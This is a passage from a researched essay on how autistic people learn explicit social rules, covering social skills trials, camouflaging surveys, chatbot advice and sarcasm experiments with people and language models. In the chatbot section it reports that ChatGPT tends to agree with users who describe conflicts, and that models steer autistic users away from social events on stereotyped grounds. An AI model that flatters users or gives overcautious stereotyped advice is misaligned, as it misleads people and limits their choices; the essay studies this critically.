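Idris and colleagues describe their trial as the first to compare PEERS with an active control, but Zheng and colleagues list an earlier one from 2014, in which a school for autistic pupils taught PEERS to 40 of them and another social skills course to 33. The Dutch trial is still the better test of the rules, because its control, ROAD, was not a social skills course.

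### The rules or the company

In another Dutch trial, parents answered questions about the skills the course had taught. Dekker, Nauta and colleagues (2018), in *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder*, assigned 122 children, mostly aged ten to twelve, to a course, the same course with support for parents and teachers, or usual care without a course. The lessons covered skills such as asking for something and responding to bullying.

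Parents of children who took either version reported better everyday social functioning, by about six points from a starting average of 83. Parents in all three groups reported less difficulty with the skills taught in the lessons, but those whose children had taken the course reported no more progress than the rest. This is strange if the lessons caused the everyday improvement, because one would expect the taught skills to improve first. The children may have gained something more general from the group, such as confidence, or their parents may have answered a broad question more hopefully than a specific one.

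In Dekker and colleagues' trial, teachers reported gains only for children in the version of the course that involved teachers. These teachers had five telephone meetings with the therapist about how to help the child practise at school. The meetings could have helped the children use their skills in class, but the teachers also learned from them who had taken the course and what to look for.

In the newest trial, *A double-masked randomised actively controlled trial of KONTAKT™ social skills toolbox* (2026), Afsharnejad's team assigned 84 autistic Australian children aged eight to twelve either to KONTAKT or to a control group that made art together. KONTAKT uses discussions, role play and homework, and each participant works towards their own goals (*The moderating role of co-occurring attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder*). Both groups met sixteen times, and children in both made clear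 progress on their personal social goals. Three months later, KONTAKT had no advantage on these goals, but its participants had better friendships, with an effect size of 0.67. Friendship was the only secondary measure that differed between the groups at that point, so this result needs to be replicated.

The team also interviewed 37 parents and 35 children from this trial. According to *I made friends a lot more easily*, most were positive about whichever group they had attended, but more of the KONTAKT children had reportedly improved their social skills. The interviews favour KONTAKT more clearly than the progress on goals does. This may be because families who knew that a programme included role plays about social situations were readier to credit it with social progress, or because families noticed the better friendships.

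It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Dekker and colleagues describe four earlier trials with a follow-up after three months. The effect was still present in two and had disappeared in a third. In the fourth, there had been an effect only in adolescents, and it had also disappeared by the follow-up.

### Social Stories, theory of mind and devices

Social Stories are much narrower than these courses. The British trial ASSSIST-2, led by the psychiatrist Barry Wright, tested them with about 250 autistic children in primary schools. Six months later, a general questionnaire about social difficulties showed no clear difference between children who had the stories and those who had only their usual support. But the children with stories did better on the goal adults chose for each of them.

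That makes sense if teaching a specific rule changes only the behaviour it covers. A child who learns to stand three feet from classmates may stop crowding them without scoring very differently on a questionnaire with dozens of other questions. But school staff read the stories with the children, so expectations may have affected how people judged progress towards the goals.

The gap between knowing and doing also appears in courses that teach theory of mind instead of rules about behaviour, for instance by having children work out what a character in a story believes. In 2014, Sue Fletcher-Watson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials and found some evidence that autistic people can learn these skills or the simpler ones that lead up to them, but little evidence that they keep them or use them in other settings. In a trial of 40 children that Sander Begeer and colleagues published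 in 2011, those who had the training became better at reasoning about what people think, but neither their own reports of empathy nor their parents' reports of social behaviour improved.

Unlike a manual, a device can help during an encounter. In 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues reported a trial of smart glasses with 71 autistic children. The glasses recognised the facial expressions of people the child looked at and named the emotions. After six weeks, children who used the glasses at home alongside their usual therapy had improved more on a parent-rated scale of social behaviour than children who had only the therapy. However, the parents knew which children had the glasses, and several other measures showed no clear advantage.

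A small Stanford trial of the chatbot Noora, published in 2025, tested a narrower skill, replying with empathy to what someone says. About 30 autistic teenagers and adults took part, and the training group practised replying to remarks on a screen, with feedback on each reply. They improved, and also gave more empathetic replies when talking to a person. This is encouraging evidence that practice with a program can carry over to conversation, although replying well to one sad remark is a small part of talking to a friend.

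Evidence on other technology is mixed. Only six of the 14 studies in *Effectiveness of Virtual Reality Technology Interventions in Improving the Social Skills* assigned participants at random. *The effect of game-based interventions on children and adolescents* pooled nine studies of games and found a medium improvement in social skills (0.59). The effect was large in children (0.81). In adolescents it was small and not significant (0.16), and only three studies covered that group.

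### From knowing to doing

Courses seem to improve people's knowledge of social skills more than their behaviour. This counts somewhat against the argument that nobody can model people, because modelling people depends more on knowledge than on performance. A teenager who knows that his classmates dislike being interrupted can predict their annoyance even if he keeps interrupting them. But the knowledge tests mostly measure whether learners know what the course recommends, and if those recommendations are inaccurate, a model built from them would predict badly. At least five things could explain why the extra knowledge changes behaviour so little, and they have different consequences for other agents.

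The comparison of manuals with recorded conversations suggests that the rules may be wrong. The trials can't test this explanation, because they compare a course with no course or with a different activity. A trial that compared PEERS with lessons based on recorded conversations would be a better test. A computer program that followed the manual would repeat any mistakes in it, but one that learned from the recordings might avoid them.

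Learners may also apply good rules too slowly, which would matter less for a faster agent. Researchers could test this by giving learners the same social problems with and without a time limit. But extra speed would help only an agent that can recognise which rule applies.

Some participants may not want to do what they have learned. A teenager may know that people expect small talk but decide that it is tiring or dishonest. This refusal isn't a sign of a poor model of other people, because the teenager has to know what is expected in order to reject it on purpose. Idris and colleagues chose motivated teenagers, but 20 of the 106 still dropped out of the courses, six for lack of motivation and six because the course didn't fit what they or their parents wanted.

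A learner may use a skill correctly and still fail because of how other people respond. A pupil can wait for a pause, join in on the right topic and still meet silence from classmates who already think he is odd. This can't explain the result of the Dutch filmed conversations, in which the strangers were told to be friendly, but it could explain why teachers notice so little. Some programmes therefore try to change the pupil's surroundings as well. *School-Based Interventions for Increasing Autistic Pupils’ Social Inclusion in Mainstream Schools* (2026) reviews 56 studies of programmes aimed at autistic pupils, their classmates, school staff or the school building. A robot would also need people to be willing to talk to it. But unfriendliness makes smooth interaction harder without making people harder to predict, since the pupil may foresee the silence quite accurately.

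Finally, the measures may be too poor to detect a real change. In the Dutch trial, fewer than half of the participants had a teacher's rating at the end of the course, and some teachers said they didn't know enough about the behaviours in the questionnaire. Unreliable ratings also reduce the effect size. A course that raises scores by 5 points has an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.25 if careless or poorly informed raters increase the standard deviation to 20. Ratings of everyday behaviour are probably less reliable than a test of facts from the lessons, so part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, and that part wouldn't be evidence about what any agent can learn.

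## Autistic people's accounts of living by explicit rules

The courses in these trials mostly lasted a few months, but some autistic adults have spent decades working out their own rules and using them every day. Their accounts suggest what people can do with an explicit model of others after far more practice.

### A library of scenes

Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, gave one of the best-known accounts to the neurologist Oliver Sacks. In his 1993 profile of her, "An Anthropologist on Mars", she describes a mental library of scenes, like videotapes, of how people behaved on different occasions. She replays and compares them to predict what someone will do in a similar situation.

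Grandin could use the library to work out quite difficult cases. When equipment kept breaking down at one plant, she noticed that it happened only when a particular man was there, and she concluded that he was sabotaging it out of jealousy. But she told Sacks that she couldn't see the jealousy in his face and had to learn to be suspicious. She needed several breakdowns to work this out, while someone who noticed his expression might have suspected him sooner.

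In *Thinking in Pictures* (1995), Grandin sorts rules into four groups: rules against really bad things, such as murder; rules of courtesy; rules against things that are illegal but not bad, such as slight speeding; and rules against what she calls "sins of the system", which bring severe penalties even though she sees little logic in them. From a rule's group, she can predict how seriously other people will take a breach without having to share their reaction. She also writes that she has stayed celibate to avoid social situations that are too complicated for her, so her rules work partly because she has limited the situations in which she needs them.

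Grandin and Sean Barron, who is also autistic, published ten rules in *Unwritten Rules of Social Relationships* (2005). The first is that rules are not absolute, because they depend on the situation and the people. Grandin and Barron both had long experience of explicit rules, and they evidently thought a useful list had to begin with this limit. Other rules are that honesty differs from diplomacy, and that not everyone who is nice to the reader is a friend. These are much vaguer than "Stand three feet away", and several give readers something to watch for without explaining how to recognise it. For example, "Know when you're turning people off" is good advice, but a reader who can't tell when a listener is bored will need more help to follow it.

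### Compensation and its upper limit

Psychologists call it compensation when someone reaches socially expected behaviour by a different route, such as deliberate reasoning. In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019) asked 136 adults to describe in writing how they compensate. Fifty-eight had an autism diagnosis, and 19 considered themselves autistic without one. The other 59 had no diagnosis and did not consider themselves autistic, but reported social difficulties.

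Livingston and colleagues distinguish shallow from deep compensation. Shallow strategies, such as laughing when someone's tone suggests a joke, are simple and inflexible. Laughing this way can hide a person's difficulty without helping them understand the joke, and participants felt that non-autistic people often saw through shallow strategies. In deep compensation, people look for patterns and combine a gesture, a facial expression and the context to infer what someone is thinking. One autistic woman described "systematically storing little patterns in each person and the context" to refer to later, which is similar to Grandin's library. Some participants said that such strategies became second nature with time.

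Most participants thought their strategies worked, though many found them tiring.

| Participants who rated their strategies as | Diagnosed | Self-identified | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or extremely successful | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Somewhat or extremely tiring | 56% | 79% | 29% |
| Something they would recommend | 51% | 47% | 64% |

Only the ratings of tiredness differed significantly between the groups. So people with and without a diagnosis may get similar results from their strategies, but autistic people seem to find them more tiring.

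Eighty-eight of the 136 also described an upper limit, where their strategies stopped working or were too slow. Unexpected turns in a conversation were especially hard, and stress, distraction, and noisy or brightly lit rooms added to the difficulty. These limits are compatible with the high ratings, since a strategy can work for most of a working day and still fail at an office party.

### Camouflaging and what it costs

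The term "camouflaging" covers both compensation and masking (hiding autistic behaviour). Masking by keeping one's hands still, for example, takes self-control but hardly any understanding of the other person, so camouflaging is weaker evidence about models of people than deep compensation is.

Hull, Petrides and colleagues surveyed 92 diagnosed autistic adults for *Putting on My Best Normal* (2017), and 86 said they had camouflaged. Respondents prepared anecdotes and whole conversations in advance, copied people they considered socially successful, and learned gestures from films. One woman played a different character, with its own clothes, for each job and group of friends.

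A common rule was to ask the other person questions. A 49-year-old woman called this "the best deflection and camouflage ever", because most people like talking about themselves. A 27-year-old woman also asked many questions, but wrote that sometimes "it doesn't work and they leave me." The PEERS warning not to be an interviewer fits her case, but she would still have to judge when she had asked too many.

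Participants most consistently mentioned exhaustion as a consequence, and many needed time alone to recover. Forty-nine of the 92 wrote about losing touch with their true selves or feeling false. Some had hidden their difficulties so well that employers or universities didn't give them the support they needed. Only a minority felt satisfied or relieved afterwards. Cage and Troxell-Whitman (2019) surveyed 262 autistic people for *Understanding the Reasons, Contexts and Costs of Camouflaging for Autistic Adults* and found poorer mental health both in those who camouflaged a lot everywhere and in those who camouflaged in some settings but not others. The survey can't show whether the camouflaging or the poorer mental health came first, because anxious people may also camouflage more.

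Many of the people Hull and colleagues surveyed camouflaged to keep a job or avoid bullying, and one had been spat at in the street. They knew fairly well how others would react if they behaved naturally. Some of their exhaustion came from acting on this accurate model of other people, so it isn't evidence that their model was poor.

Formal coaching can be tiring in the same way. The autistic blogger M. Kelter wrote in 2017 about trying to apply it during conversations, moving his arms in the approved ways while watching how the other person gestured and spoke. It left him with "an equal mix of fatigue and alienation" and feeling like a marionette. Someone who is concentrating on their arm movements has less attention left for working out what the other person means.

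In the 2012 video *I Stim, Therefore I Am*, the autistic scholar Remi Yergeau acts out trying to pause for two seconds at a comma and three at a full stop, then loses track and swears. It is hard to count while talking, and if a speaker paused that long, someone else would usually start talking.

### Familiar situations and familiar people

Much of this suggests that explicit rules work in slow, familiar settings and fail in new or fast ones, or in groups. Livingston and colleagues' participants found a structured conversation with one person, such as a doctor's appointment, easier than a party. One man thought he could make "all the right choices" if he could choose "offline with more time to reflect". A reader of the blog Autistic Science Person says that slow processing of sights and sounds makes the instructions on a worksheet about expected behaviour impossible to follow in "real time".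 Another reader found it helpful to learn what people do in one setting, and started enjoying school dances after somebody taught her to dance.

A situation can be familiar even when the person is not. People in both surveys put more effort into camouflaging or compensation when they met someone new than with close friends and family. But first meetings follow a fairly familiar course of greetings, small talk and questions about work, so people can prepare for them. Several of Livingston and colleagues' participants had trouble later, when their strategies failed to turn an acquaintance into a friend. This fits the finding from conversation analysis that friends develop their own norms, which no general list could contain. Some of these friendships may have failed for other reasons, though, such as exhaustion or the other person discovering that an interest was faked.

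Communication can be difficult even when people have time to think. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 autistic workers for *It's the only thing I can trust*. The workers asked for help with written and spoken communication about equally often, even though an email can be reread as many times as they like. All of them had trouble getting clear enough instructions at work. If a manager writes "Let's get this done soon" and means by lunchtime, rereading the message won't reveal the deadline.

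One woman in Livingston and colleagues' survey said she found social life easier in Britain because people there value reserve, which came naturally to her. Many participants also said they understood people like themselves better than they understood non-autistic people, as the double empathy problem predicts.

The pattern therefore holds only roughly, and it rests on people's impressions of when they do well. Neither survey tested those impressions by varying the speed of a conversation or the number of people in it. If the impressions are right, a faster agent could get past part of the upper limit. Speed would help much less where information is missing, or where two friends have rules they never told anyone.

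### Asking a chatbot

Many autistic people now use ChatGPT and similar chatbots to work through part of a social problem at a slower pace. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Jang and colleagues had their 11 participants ask two advisers questions from their own working lives, such as how to form connections at a conference. One adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-4. The other was a graduate student whom the researchers presented as a second chatbot, so that participants wouldn't worry about offending a person.

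| Average rating from 1 to 7 | GPT-4 | Disguised student |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding the participant | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |
| Willingness to use it again | 6.00 | 4.35 |

Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. Its ratings were still higher after the researchers slowed it down and matched the length of its answers to the student's, so speed and length don't fully explain the preference. Participants valued being able to ask without fear of reprisal. One had found that asking for specifics at work made her look as if she needed "hand-holding". Garfinkel's students met the same reaction when they asked friends to explain ordinary remarks, and a chatbot lets users avoid it.

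A job coach who specialises in supporting neurodivergent people read the conversations and was much less impressed. She thought GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions, treated users as if they weren't autistic, and gave some advice that could harm them. Both judgements deserve some weight, because the participants knew what they found useful and the coach had more experience of what tends to go wrong at work. Nobody followed up to see whether the advice worked. The student was also a fairly weak comparison, with three years' work experience and no prior knowledge of the participants.

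People use chatbots both to interpret messages and to write them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT written between January 2023 and September 2025 by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some pasted in confusing messages to look for a hidden meaning, and others asked for a politer version of a blunt draft. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had got only a vague reply about "later", and ChatGPT turned this into a calm request that the colleague take the lead. These uses aren't limited to autistic people. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) describes many Reddit users who have ChatGPT draft messages for difficult conversations.

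Some users warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with them. This could be a serious problem when someone asks whether a partner or colleague is manipulating them, because the program has only one side of the story and may accept it. Another user relied on ChatGPT for every email until it felt as if algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". A correct reply can therefore be as inauthentic as a well-rehearsed script. However, posts on social media overrepresent people with strong feelings about ChatGPT, and Ma and colleagues present the study as preliminary.

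Users who want more personal advice may mention that they are autistic, but this can bring stereotypes into the answer. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested six language models on everyday choices. In one, coworkers have invited a tired user for drinks, and the user asks whether to go or rest. The team collected 345,000 responses and compared the advice with and without a mention of autism. They also checked how the advice changed when the user directly stated a stereotypical trait, such as poor social skills.

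When the user mentioned autism, the models more often advised staying away from social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Some of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found this caution supportive, but others found it infantilising and worried that it would discourage vulnerable users from seeking the company they needed. Resting may be the right choice for a user who is worn out. But knowing only that someone is autistic is little help in predicting whether they would enjoy a social event, and a friend who knew them would have much better grounds for advice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

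Other researchers are building tools for this purpose. Eight autistic people who tried the texting application described in *TwIPS* (2024) found it a convenient way to get clarification. According to *NeuroBridge* (2025), most such tools push autistic people to adapt to dominant norms. The tool it describes instead uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating.

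### Who answers, and what they can know

The people in the compensation and camouflaging surveys could describe their social lives at length in writing. Livingston and colleagues' diagnosed participants wrote more than 1,300 words each on average. Hull and colleagues note that their results can't be generalised to autistic people who have an intellectual disability or can't express themselves in written English. Their advertisement also asked for people interested in "coping behaviours", which probably put off some who had none. *Consolidating a framework of autistic camouflaging strategies* (Nel, Spedding and Malcolm-Smith, 2025) combines reports from 2,669 adults, but this larger sample has the same problem, because it too includes only people who were able and willing to describe what they do.

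Selective memory can also distort these accounts, since someone who has just had a humiliating lunch may forget ten that went well. Cook, Crane and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem in *Camouflaging in an everyday social context* by filming 17 autistic adults talking with a stranger and then asking them about the film. These participants also described fatigue and anxiety, so such complaints don't seem to come only from selective memory.

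A film can't help people recall strategies they never noticed using. Someone may remember deciding to ask a question but not the slight change in the listener's face that prompted it. The accounts may therefore overstate the role of explicit rules in successes that partly depended on habit, especially among people whose strategies have become automatic.

Neither survey questioned the people the participants had talked to. A participant who called her strategies successful may have meant that she got through the meeting, or that her colleagues liked her, but neither outcome would show that she had understood them. Her colleagues might also have noticed less awkwardness than she feared. Researchers could check understanding by asking each person separately, straight after a conversation, what they had meant and what they thought the other had meant.

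## Experiments on understanding sarcasm

Understanding of sarcasm is easier to test than most kinds of understanding. Someone who says "Nice weather" in a storm is complaining, and a listener who agrees that it's lovely has plainly missed the point. Sarcastic remarks are also common. *Teaching children with autism to detect and respond to sarcasm* (Persicke, Tarbox and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 62 ten-minute conversations in which 8% of turns were ironic, and just over a quarter of the ironic remarks were sarcastic.

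Irony is a broader term than sarcasm and also includes exaggeration, understatement and rhetorical questions. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* describes sarcasm as irony that mocks or criticises a particular person, as when someone says "Congratulations, perfect cooking!" about a burnt chicken. Many experimenters use the two words interchangeably.

### What the listener has to work out

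In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can mean something other than what they say. He thought that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, or, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, trying to communicate sensibly. Cooperative speakers normally follow certain maxims. They say what they believe to be true, give enough information, stay relevant and speak clearly. But a speaker can also break a maxim so openly that the listener is bound to notice. In the storm, the listener can then reason as follows:

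1. She says the weather is nice, but we can both see the storm.
2. She can't believe what she said, and she knows that I can tell.
3. If she is still trying to communicate sensibly, she must mean something else.
4. The obvious candidate is the opposite, that the weather is dreadful.

Grice later saw that saying the opposite of what you mean isn't enough to make a remark ironic. In a 1978 paper, he imagines two people passing a car with a smashed window. One of them says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact," and then explains to his baffled companion that he was ironically pointing out the broken window. The remark is openly false and its opposite is true, yet nobody would hear it as irony. Grice suggested that irony has to express a feeling or a judgement, and this speaker expresses neither.

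Two later theories explain more about that judgement. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes a thought that somebody had, or might have had, to show what she thinks of it. "Nice weather" may echo the forecast, or the friend who insisted on a picnic. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig replied in 1984 that the speaker pretends to be someone foolish enough to admire the weather, and expects her listener to notice the pretence. On either theory, the listener has to find the target of the remark as well as reverse its meaning. The friend can laugh along if the target is the forecast, but may owe the speaker an apology if it is the picnic.

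The echo theory also explains why sarcastic praise is easier to follow than sarcastic blame. People understand "Nice weather" in a storm because they nearly always hope for sunshine, but "Terrible weather" on a sunny day puzzles them unless somebody had predicted rain. Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg found this pattern in experiments published in 1989. People also expect each other to be punctual and helpful, so a late guest can understand "You're early" without an earlier remark for it to echo. A listener who didn't know these norms would find it hard to tell what the remark was echoing.

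### Why a false remark may not be sarcastic

People say false things for reasons other than sarcasm, so a teacher's simple rule that a plainly false remark is sarcastic would sometimes be wrong.

| Why someone says "Nice weather" in a storm | Does she believe it? | Does she want the listener to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: she hasn't looked outside since a sunny breakfast | Yes | Yes |
| Lie: she is on the phone and wants a friend to drive over | No | Yes |
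| Joke: she is talking nonsense to make a child laugh | No | No |
| Sarcasm: she is mocking the forecast | No | No |

To rule out a mistake or a lie, the listener must work out what the speaker believes and what she wants him to believe. He must also work out whether she is criticising anything, because that separates sarcasm from a joke. A rule that looks for false statements also misses some sarcasm. "You certainly know a lot" can be an insult to a show-off who does know a lot, and "Could you be any louder?" is a question, so it is neither true nor false.

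*(RSA)^2* (2025) presents a formal model in which the listener infers the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony, along with her meaning. A much simpler calculation of the same kind shows how much the inference depends on the situation. Suppose people speak ironically about the weather one time in ten, and call bad weather nice when they do. A listener who can see a storm thinks there is only a 1% chance that the speaker finds the weather nice. If the speaker calls it nice, the weight for sincere praise is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the weight for irony is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, so irony is eleven times as likely.

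Suppose someone in another town reads the same words in an email without knowing what the weather is like where the writer is. For him, sincere praise gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and irony gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so sincere praise is nine times as likely. He reasons as well as the first listener but misunderstands because he doesn't know about the weather.

### How well autistic people understand irony

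In 1993, Francesca Happé tested whether understanding irony depends on theory of mind. She grouped autistic participants by their results on false-belief tests. Those who passed only the simpler tests, about what one person believes, understood metaphors but had trouble with irony. Those who could also work out what one person believes about another person's belief understood both. The groups were very small, but the pattern fits the table above, where telling a lie from a joke requires understanding a belief about a belief.

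In 1994, Happé published the Strange Stories, a test in which participants explain why characters say things they don't literally mean. The reasons include sarcasm, jokes, lies and white lies. Autistic participants often explained a remark by what the character thought or wanted, but their explanations fit the story less often than other people's did. They noticed that the words weren't literally true but had trouble choosing among the possible reasons.

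Later research suggests that language ability plays a larger role. In 2018, Tamar Kalandadze and colleagues pooled 41 studies of figurative language, including metaphor, irony and sarcasm. Autistic participants understood less overall than non-autistic participants, with an effect size of 0.57. But the difference was small and not significant when the two groups had similar language ability, and it was larger for metaphor than for irony and sarcasm. If theory of mind were the main obstacle, we would expect a larger difference for irony.

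But comparing people with similar language ability may leave out some autistic people whose social difficulties slowed their language, because people learn much of their language through conversation. Results also differ between studies. *Shutdowns Are Like You’re Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death*, a review of research on metaphor, notes that some studies still find a difference between groups with similar verbal ability, and that results may depend on whether participants choose an answer or explain the meaning in their own words.

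Averages can also hide large differences between autistic children. *The atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children* (2022) reports that 18 autistic children understood irony very poorly while six got almost everything right, so autism alone doesn't prevent a child from understanding irony. In a 2011 study by Penny Pexman and colleagues, autistic children recognised ironic criticism as accurately as other children did, but differences in where they looked and how long they took to answer suggested that they processed it differently. They were also less accurate at judging why people use irony, for example to be funny. This pattern resembles the compensation that autistic adults describe.

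In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter gave a series of theory of mind tasks to 184 children aged three to twelve, some autistic and some deaf. Sarcasm was the hardest task for every group. *Figurative language processing in atypical populations* describes a study in which non-autistic children also found irony the hardest kind of figurative language. Many autistic children may therefore be late to understand sarcasm rather than unable to learn it, although tests of different children at different ages can't show that any one child will learn to understand it.

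Some sarcasm may not need much theory of mind. *The Relationship between Comprehension of Figurative Language by Japanese Children* (Oi, Tanaka and Ohoka, 2013) starts from the odd finding that Japanese autistic children understood sarcasm as well as other children, even without the reasoning about beliefs that it seems to require, yet had trouble with other irony. Oi and colleagues suspected that the sarcastic phrases were more conventional than the other irony. A child who has often heard "That's just great" after an accident can learn it as a set phrase, much as people learn "How are you?" as a greeting. This would help with familiar sarcasm but not with new ironic remarks.

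Speakers also signal irony with their voice and face. As its title suggests, *Attenuated impression of irony created by the mismatch of verbal and nonverbal cues in patients with autism spectrum disorder* concerns autistic people's weaker impression of irony when someone's words and manner don't match. Written stories avoid this difficulty but leave out a cue that helps many listeners.

### Teaching three children to recognise sarcasm

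Persicke and colleagues taught sarcasm to three autistic children aged six and seven. They started with the rule "When someone says the opposite of what they mean, they are probably being sarcastic." The children then watched short videos, such as one of a child creeping along on a skateboard while the therapist said, "Wow, he is going really fast." The therapist asked them what she had said, whether she meant it and why she had said it. Later the children practised in ordinary conversation with two therapists and a parent or nanny, at home and in places such as a park. The adults exaggerated their tone and expression at first, then gradually stopped.

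Before the training, two of the three children never responded correctly to a sarcastic remark. One protested, "No, worms are not yummy!" Afterwards, all three responded correctly to most remarks they had not heard in training, including remarks from new people and in a new place. Two still did so three months later. The training worked better than the social skills courses because the skill carried over from the lessons to ordinary conversation.

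The stated rule may have contributed little. The children were taught to look for a gap between what people say and what they mean, but a child who already knew what people meant would hardly need the rule. Persicke and colleagues accept that practice alone might have worked just as quickly. The children also had years of earlier teaching in skills such as reading facial expressions and recognising other people's beliefs.

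The sarcastic remarks in the test were easy to spot because they contradicted something obvious, such as the size of an object or the child's own favourite food. None of the false remarks was a lie or a mistake, so a child could do well with the faulty rule that false remarks are sarcastic. Smiling or laughing counted as understanding sarcasm, and any response except disagreement counted as correct for a sincere remark, so a child who smiled at everything would have got full marks. But two of the children made up sarcastic remarks during the sessions, and the third did so at home, according to his mother, which suggests that they had learned more than when to smile.

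### Sarcasm by email

Non-autistic adults usually recognise a friend's sarcasm in person, but do much worse when they can't hear the friend's voice. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students emailed each other statements about everyday subjects such as campus food, some serious and some sarcastic. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone nearly 80% of the time. The partners were right just over half the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Students who heard the statements spoken were right about three quarters of the time.

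Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A sender "hears" the sarcasm in her head as she types and forgets that the reader can't. The readers were also overconfident, and thought they had recognised about 90% of the tones correctly. So non-autistic people can lack the information they need to understand someone without noticing.

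The task was harder than communicating by email usually is, because the senders had to use prepared statements and couldn't add a hint. Colleagues who had sat through the same two-hour meeting would probably understand "What a great use of our time" without one. Still, later experiments at Chatham University had similar results. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* reports that readers of emails and texts often took a friendly joke as an insult, or an insult as praise.

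### GPT-4 and the new curtains

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave language models and people the same written tests. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it 15 times, in separate chats. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, did better than the people at recognising irony and understanding hints. The older GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 did worse than the people at recognising irony.

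GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, in which someone causes offence without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 identified such remarks as hurtful, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that this wasn't stated in the story. That is literally true, but the test counts only "no" as correct, because people assume that a friend wouldn't be so rude on purpose.

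When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They conclude that it could infer the answer but wouldn't commit to it, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to state things without evidence. Someone who asked only the first question might have concluded that GPT-4 didn't understand tact.

LLaMA2 got almost every faux pas question right, but the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit, while LLaMA2 answered these stories much as it answered neutral ones. Its high score came largely from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

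Baron-Cohen and colleagues found in 1999 that autistic children recognised fewer faux pas than other children, even though they could pass false-belief tests. The experiment with GPT-4 gives a reason to interpret such results carefully. An autistic child who says "I don't know, it doesn't say" may be unable to guess what Lisa knew, or may think that a guess isn't a proper answer. Asking the child whether it's more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know would help to tell these explanations apart.

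One set of stories is also a narrow basis for comparing models with people. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Strachan and colleagues' main faux pas score is based on only one question per story. It also describes a study that used the children's version of the test, where GPT-4 scored 60% and people scored about 90%.

### Tests of newer models

Results from newer tests vary widely with the material. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) measured what share of a set of difficult sarcastic posts each model recognised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found all of them and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini found 99%, but GPT-5 Nano, a still smaller model from the same family, found 4.6%. The two best models also classified the other posts almost perfectly, so they weren't just calling everything sarcastic. Testing only GPT-5 Nano would have suggested that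 machines can't reliably recognise sarcasm.

The hardest recent test, from *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses real comments from Chinese social media whose indirect meaning depends on the preceding discussion. It has 4,735 questions, written with the help of eight models, and each offers five plausible interpretations. Recognising irony isn't enough to choose correctly, because several of the wrong answers may also be ironic but have the wrong target or kind of wordplay.

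| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (a sample of 300 questions) | 90.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.7% |
| Average of all eight models | 68.7% |
| The eight models with the comment alone | 29.6% |
| Guessing | 20% |

The models' ranking is less informative than it looks, because each model's score excludes the questions it wrote. Claude's score omits some of the easiest questions, and Llama's omits some of the hardest. But the gap between people and models is large, and newer models would have to improve a good deal to close it.

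Some of the models' mistakes were sophisticated. Under an advertisement for a religious visa that stressed the applicant's wealth, somebody wrote "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across", changing a Buddhist saying about salvation. GPT-5.5 interpreted this as serious moral criticism, while Hong and colleagues interpreted it as amusement at the odd combination of religion and wealth. DeepSeek interpreted a cruel joke about a lawyer with Down syndrome as praise for her achievement. Training the models to be careful or polite may have contributed to these mistakes, as with GPT-4's answers about the curtains, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

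Other kinds of indirect meaning also cause trouble. In *(RSA)^2*, each ironic remark came with four possible meanings, and language models tended to favour the literal one or one that repeated the speaker's words. Making the models reason explicitly about the speaker's strategy somewhat reduced this tendency. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for "if" sentences. People who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five pounds" usually conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow it. The sentence doesn't strictly mean that, and when a literal reading competed with an inferred one like this, the models chose the literal one.

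### Who decides what a remark meant

Hong and colleagues' annotators decided which answers were correct without asking the people who wrote the comments. The human score of 90.8% therefore shows that readers with similar backgrounds agree with each other. On the questions that the annotators had to revise, people agreed with the official answer only 64% of the time, and no model reached 40%.

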